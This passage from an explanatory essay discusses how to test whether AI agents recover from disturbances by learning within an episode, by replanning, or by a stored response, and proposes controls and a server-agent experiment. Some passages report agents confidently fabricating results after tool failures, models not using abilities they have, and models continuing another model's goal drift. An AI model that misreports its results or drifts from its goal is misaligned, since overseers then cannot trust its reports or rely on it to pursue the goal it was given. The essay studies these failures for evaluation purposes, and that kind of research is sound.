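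A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that is not very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

One of Everitt and colleagues' tasks is about gathering information. The model has three to five blocks with heights between 5 and 10 cm and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers calculate the score in three steps.

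1. They give the model a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of this size on every block and then stacks the two that seem tallest. This gives the performance with full use of the model's capabilities.
3. They compare the model's real towers with these simulated towers and with towers of two blocks picked at random.

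With four blocks, two picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.35 cm. Its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

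In one printed run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of similar height. It measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but took none and built a poor pair of towers. By the calculation used for the two arms, telling a 9 cm block from an 8 cm one with about 5% error takes four readings of each. In another printed run, on the two-block task, the same model dealt with the noise by taking four readings of each of the two blocks that looked tallest, and it built the best tower.

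A longer prompt doesn't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, they generally did better than on the combined task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

These results count against treating weak exploration as a reason to credit a recovery to goal pursuit. If a model can gather evidence but doesn't, its weak exploration is a sign of low goal-directedness by this measure, so that inference may be backwards. If the model can't gather evidence, its weak exploration doesn't show how goal-directed it is. An agent that can recover from only 30% of disturbances, and does recover from 30%, would score 1.

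When applied to recoveries, the measure is limited because it covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and a model trained to be brief may stop taking measurements to serve that aim instead. It also compares performance, not the process behind it, so an agent with a good stored response could score as highly as one that plans.

Another test by Everitt and colleagues comes closer to measuring recovery. The model must build a tower of 15 blocks, which falls when it reaches a certain height, and can then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding shows persistence but doesn't require finding a new route. A model that repeats its earlier actions would also do well, a problem that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge for their count of repeated measurements.

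Arghal and colleagues made the whole grid visible, so the model never had to search for the goal or remember what it had seen. They did this because even leading models had wandered back and forth in partly hidden grids, which made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. With the whole grid visible, a wrong move can't be due to missing information, but the model also has much less to learn during the run.

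## Tests that separate learning from other causes of recovery

An agent that recovered from a disturbance by learning relies on results gathered since the disturbance began. Removing those results should force the agent to learn again, but should leave a stored response or knowledge from before the disturbance intact. OpenAI used this idea in 2019 to test a robot hand.

### The robot hand that lost its memory

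*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that learned in simulation to handle the cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary program worked out the solution, so the controller only had to carry out the face turns and cube flips. The controller was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one moment to the next. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it could store anything it learned during a run only in these numbers. The training simulations varied widely in properties such as gravity and the cube's size and mass.

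The researchers put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube, but the researchers did not measure how well. It might also have managed this without any learning, by using a grip that suits almost any cube.

The researchers ran the timed tests in simulation, with 10,000 trials of up to 50 flips. After the 10th and 30th flips, they erased the controller's memory, changed the physics or disabled a random joint. In undisturbed runs, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the memory slowed the flips again, but they then returned to normal speed.

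The erasure didn't change the hand, the cube or the physics, so the slowdown must have come from losing something in the memory, possibly only short-lived information such as what the fingers had just been doing. The researchers also trained small networks to predict the physics from the memory. The predictions were close to guesses at the start of a run, but later they were right more than 80% of the time about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and 50% to 60% of the time about its mass. The controller had therefore learned some facts about its surroundings during the run, which makes relearning a good explanation for the recovery.

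The slowdown after the erasure was much smaller than the one at the start of a run. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the cube already being well placed in the hand by then. They also timed only the trials that reached all 50 flips. If they had included shorter trials, the hardest simulations would have dropped out early, and the average would have improved even if the controller had learned nothing.

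When a joint broke partway through a run, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the controller never did quite as well as in runs where the joint was broken from the start. It may still have been relying on outdated information, or it may have had less time to adapt.

The same test is harder to interpret for a prompted language model than for this controller. The controller practised on many versions of one task, so training favoured using the memory to adapt. A general-purpose language model may have had no such practice, although agents like those of Jiang and colleagues have. The model's training text also contains a great deal about servers, which makes a stored response more likely. Researchers can set the controller's memory to zero in one step, but a prompt mixes results with instructions, earlier facts and the wording of past commands, which the model may copy.

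### Six controls and their predictions

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the server agent. Replanning here relies only on what the agent knew before the usual command failed.

| Control | Within-episode learning | Replanning | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the steps since the change | The agent has to search again | It sees the error once, then goes back to the right remedy | It sees the error once, then repeats its usual remedy |
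| Substitute steps from another run | It prefers what worked in that run | It prefers what the listing supports | It uses its usual remedy |
| Remove or invert the results of its attempts | It doesn't settle on a remedy, or settles on a wrong one | Little change | Little change |
| Rename the actions | It recovers, perhaps more slowly | It recovers if it still knows what each action does | It fails if the response depends on the names |
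| Plot performance by attempt | Wrong remedies come first | The right remedy comes first | The same remedy comes first in every run |
| Test the model on a matched bandit | It finds the best arm about as fast as it found the remedy | It may do much worse on the bandit | It may do much worse on the bandit |

### Deleting or replacing the history

To run the deletion test, a researcher lets the agent recover, removes from the prompt the steps taken since the change, and lets the agent continue. The researcher also has to return the server to its earlier state, because a disk that the agent has already connected would make the second recovery easier, as the well-placed cube did.

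A test that deletes the record of earlier attempts must also delete the agent's own notes. Jiang and colleagues trained one Minesweeper agent that kept only its notes on earlier attempts and another that kept both the notes and the full record. The agent with only notes solved 80.5% of its boards, and the agent with both solved 74.4%, so notes alone can preserve what an agent has learned. Deleting only part of the record may also leave too much information. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Gemma 4 models improved little when they could see two earlier attempts instead of one, but more when they could see three.

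If a failed command and its error are deleted from the prompt, the agent will probably repeat the command, whatever caused it to recover the first time. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, deleted failed tool calls from the prompt of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The share of its failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. The model always generated its most probable text, so when a deletion restored an earlier prompt, the model produced the same command again. The agent's behavior is therefore informative only after it has seen the error again.

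Editing a prompt can also change a model's behaviour without removing any relevant information. Woo and colleagues deleted a failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's earlier message. When the model could not fix the error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original history but only 2% with the edited one. It stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the prompt and the same note followed in a new message. Researchers should therefore also delete an equally long stretch of irrelevant steps and compare the effects.

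Replacing the agent's history with one from another run is a stronger test, because an agent that learns from its history should then make a particular wrong choice. If a mirror site worked in the other run but only the local disk works in the current run, it should try the mirror first. However, an agent that imitates its prompt may do the same.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this kind of imitation in a simulation of share trading. The models had instructions to maximize profit, while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but newer models did not when they ran the simulation from the start. When newer models took over GPT-4o-mini's run after 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. To separate learning from imitation,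 a test should substitute a history that contains more attempts at a remedy that failed than at the one that worked.

A history of earlier attempts can also help an agent that isn't learning from what happened in them. Kwon and colleagues report that shuffled or corrupted histories improved later attempts about as much as real histories did.

### Changing the results or the names

If a researcher hides every result, the agent gets no sign that its usual command has failed, so under all three explanations it has no reason to change anything. The researcher should therefore leave the first error in place and change only the results of later attempts.

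One version, which psychologists call yoking, keeps the number of successes the same but breaks their link to the agent's actions. In a classic experiment, one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog received the same shocks whatever it did. A critic, Church, pointed out that the dogs differed as individuals and that the timing of the shocks always suited the dog in control better.

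Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, avoided the first problem by using identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In his first experiment, the two copies received the same rewards but practised different answers. The copy that controlled its rewards gave the rewarded pair of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the yoked copy. Schulz studied learning in the weights, but this weakness would also affect tests of learning from a prompt. He then fixed the answers in advance, so that only the link between answers and rewards differed. The copy whose rewards followed its answers still learned a new task faster. A researcher testing an agent could similarly keep the commands in its history fixed and rearrange only the results.

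If making the rewards random doesn't change performance, the model may still have learned from the rest of the record. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, gave GPT-4o random rewards in three simple games. They reasoned that if it played as well as with true rewards, it must be using knowledge from training. But in one of the games, Frozen Lake, the player has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and the record of moves shows which squares were safe even if the rewards are random.

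A current model's results are also hard to interpret. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on physical tasks, with 20 attempts at each, with or without giving it the official results. With the results, its success rate at putting utensils in a holder rose from 45% to 95%, but its success rate at tightening a nut fell from 60% to 30%. Each figure comes from a single series of attempts in which the model's notes carried over, so one bad note could have affected many attempts. The model may also have been able to see whether it had succeeded without being given the official results.

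Renaming the actions removes any hints in their names. It can also slow learning, as it did when Monea and colleagues used meaningless labels, so a slower recovery is not evidence against learning. After the change, a model could still recover without learning by following a general stored routine, such as trying the next tool on the list. The new names can also introduce biases, so researchers should assign them differently across runs. Schulz did this by repeating each test with the two answer tokens swapped.

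### Attempt curves and matched bandits

Song and colleagues compare runs with and without rewards by plotting the best score so far, which can never fall. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts by luck will have succeeded at least once in 49% of runs after three attempts and in 67% after five. A rise in such a curve is therefore not evidence of learning, though the difference between two curves can be informative.

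An average success rate can also rise gradually when no single run improves gradually. If every run jumps from failure to lasting success at one of five attempts, each equally likely, the average rises steadily from 20% to 100%. Individual runs also show how many wrong remedies the agent tried first, which is better evidence of trial and error than a rising average.

An agent's scores can level off before it reaches the best possible result. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 5 that scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in a game about combining gems. After one combination failed, the agent's prompt came to forbid a whole class of combinations, including many it had never tried. The agent may have stopped improving because it drew too broad a lesson from one failure.

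For the bandit control, the researcher gives the same model a bandit with the same number of options, success rates and number of tries as the server task. The model's success rate on the bandit is an estimate of how often it would recover by learning, a figure that was invented for the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. The estimate is rough because a bandit has no error messages and the model may put more or less effort into it than into the server task, as Everitt and colleagues found with measuring blocks.

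### A study that rules out learning

In a February 2026 grid-world study, Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B no opportunity to learn from its earlier moves, then examined its choices and internal activity for signs that it was pursuing the goal.

A move counted as correct if it was on a shortest path to the goal. Accuracy fell from 97% on 7 by 7 grids to 79% on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, which is evidence against a stored response tied to one layout or direction. Irrelevant objects did affect the model. When there were two shortest paths and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

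Arghal and colleagues estimated how the model represented the grid by training probes, small networks that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were about 75% accurate. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they often missed walls. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's map. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

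That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Averaged over grid sizes, 87% of moves were correct on the real grid and 83% on the probe's map, so the map predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance.

Other probes predicted the model's next moves. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because an agent crossing a grid often moves in the same direction several times in a row.

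The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time had no effect in 456 trials, while replacing it in all layers always changed the move. The probes therefore show that the information was present, but not that the model used it in the form the probes found.

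The design rules out within-episode learning because the prompt in the main task contained the rules and the current grid but no earlier moves or results. However, nothing changed unexpectedly during a run, so the study doesn't test recovery. It also can't distinguish planning a route from a stored skill at reading grids. If researchers blocked the path halfway through a run, any recovery would have to come from replanning or a stored response.

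The version with hidden squares, which Arghal and colleagues abandoned, would have required learning. Its prompt included the full history, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1 both reasoned about their current position and largely ignored their past moves.

### A design for the server agent

A test of the server agent could combine several of these controls. The researcher builds 80 simulated servers with different libraries and error messages. The agent has to install twelve libraries on each server. The usual command works five times, then stops working and returns an error that gives no reason.

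There are five other sources, such as a mirror site and a local disk, and only one has the version of the libraries the user asked for. Each source is the right one on 16 servers, so an agent that always tries the same source first is right 20% of the time. In some conditions, an earlier file listing shows copies in two sources, one the right version and one an old version. An agent that takes any copy it sees in the listing is right half the time.

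The researcher saves each run at the first failure and continues it in six ways. Four of these continuations add a scripted record in which source X fails, source Y installs the sixth library, and X and then Z fail on the seventh. An agent that now chooses Y isn't just repeating the most frequent choice, X, or the most recent, Z. The table shows how often each explanation predicts that the agent will choose the right source next.

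| Condition | Learning | Replanning | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No listing or record | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2. Listing only | 20% | Near 100% | 20% to 50% |
| 3. Record only | Near 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 4. Record only, with irrelevant earlier steps deleted | Near 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 5. Record with neutral messages instead of results | About 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6. Listing points to Z, but the record shows that Y worked | Chooses Y | Chooses Z | Chooses its usual source |

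Condition 1 is the deletion test for condition 3, and condition 4 tests whether deleting text has an effect in itself. In condition 6, the record comes from a server where a different source works, so the record conflicts with the listing.

One run per server and condition makes 480 runs for each model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

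7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 78 runs.

The runs should come from 80 different servers, because repeated runs on a few servers would be less independent. Woo and colleagues, for example, took 30 failure points from only six coding sessions, and leaving out one session could raise the p-value for one of their main comparisons from about 0.03 to 0.077.

Every server has a working source so that an agent isn't marked as failing for correctly giving up. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework that adds tool failures to existing benchmarks, focuses its main evaluation on solvable tasks for a similar reason.

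A program should check which source the agent called and whether the libraries load, because the agent's own report may be false. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool failure ended with the agent confidently making up a result. Language models are also unreliable judges of what an agent did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models scored 0.58 when they sorted behaviour into categories, but 0.91 when they compared answers with the known truth.

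The scripted record tests whether the agent can use results, but not whether it would look for them. In condition 1, the researcher therefore lets the agent continue alone to the twelfth library. If it never retries a source that failed, it will try an average of two wrong sources before it finds the right one. If it chooses at random each time, it will average four. A stored routine that works through a fixed list would also average two. At the seventh library, though, the routine would start again at the top of the list, while an agent that has learned would start with the source that worked.

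The same model also plays 80 five-armed bandits in which one arm always gives a reward and the others never do. If it needs far more tries there than on the servers, something other than trial and error probably helped it on the servers. Both tests use results without noise, because sources as noisy as the hard bandit's arms would take far more tries to tell apart than twelve libraries allow.

High scores only in condition 2 would support replanning, while high scores only in conditions 3 and 4 would support learning. If the agent chose the same source on nearly every server, a stored response would be the best explanation. The researcher could then rename the sources to test whether the preference depends on the name.

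A capable agent may do well in conditions 2 and 3, because it can plan from a listing and learn from results. In that case, the log of the original recovery is more useful. If the agent had seen the listing and went straight to the local disk, it probably replanned. If it tried two other sources first, then used the disk for every remaining library, it probably learned during the run.
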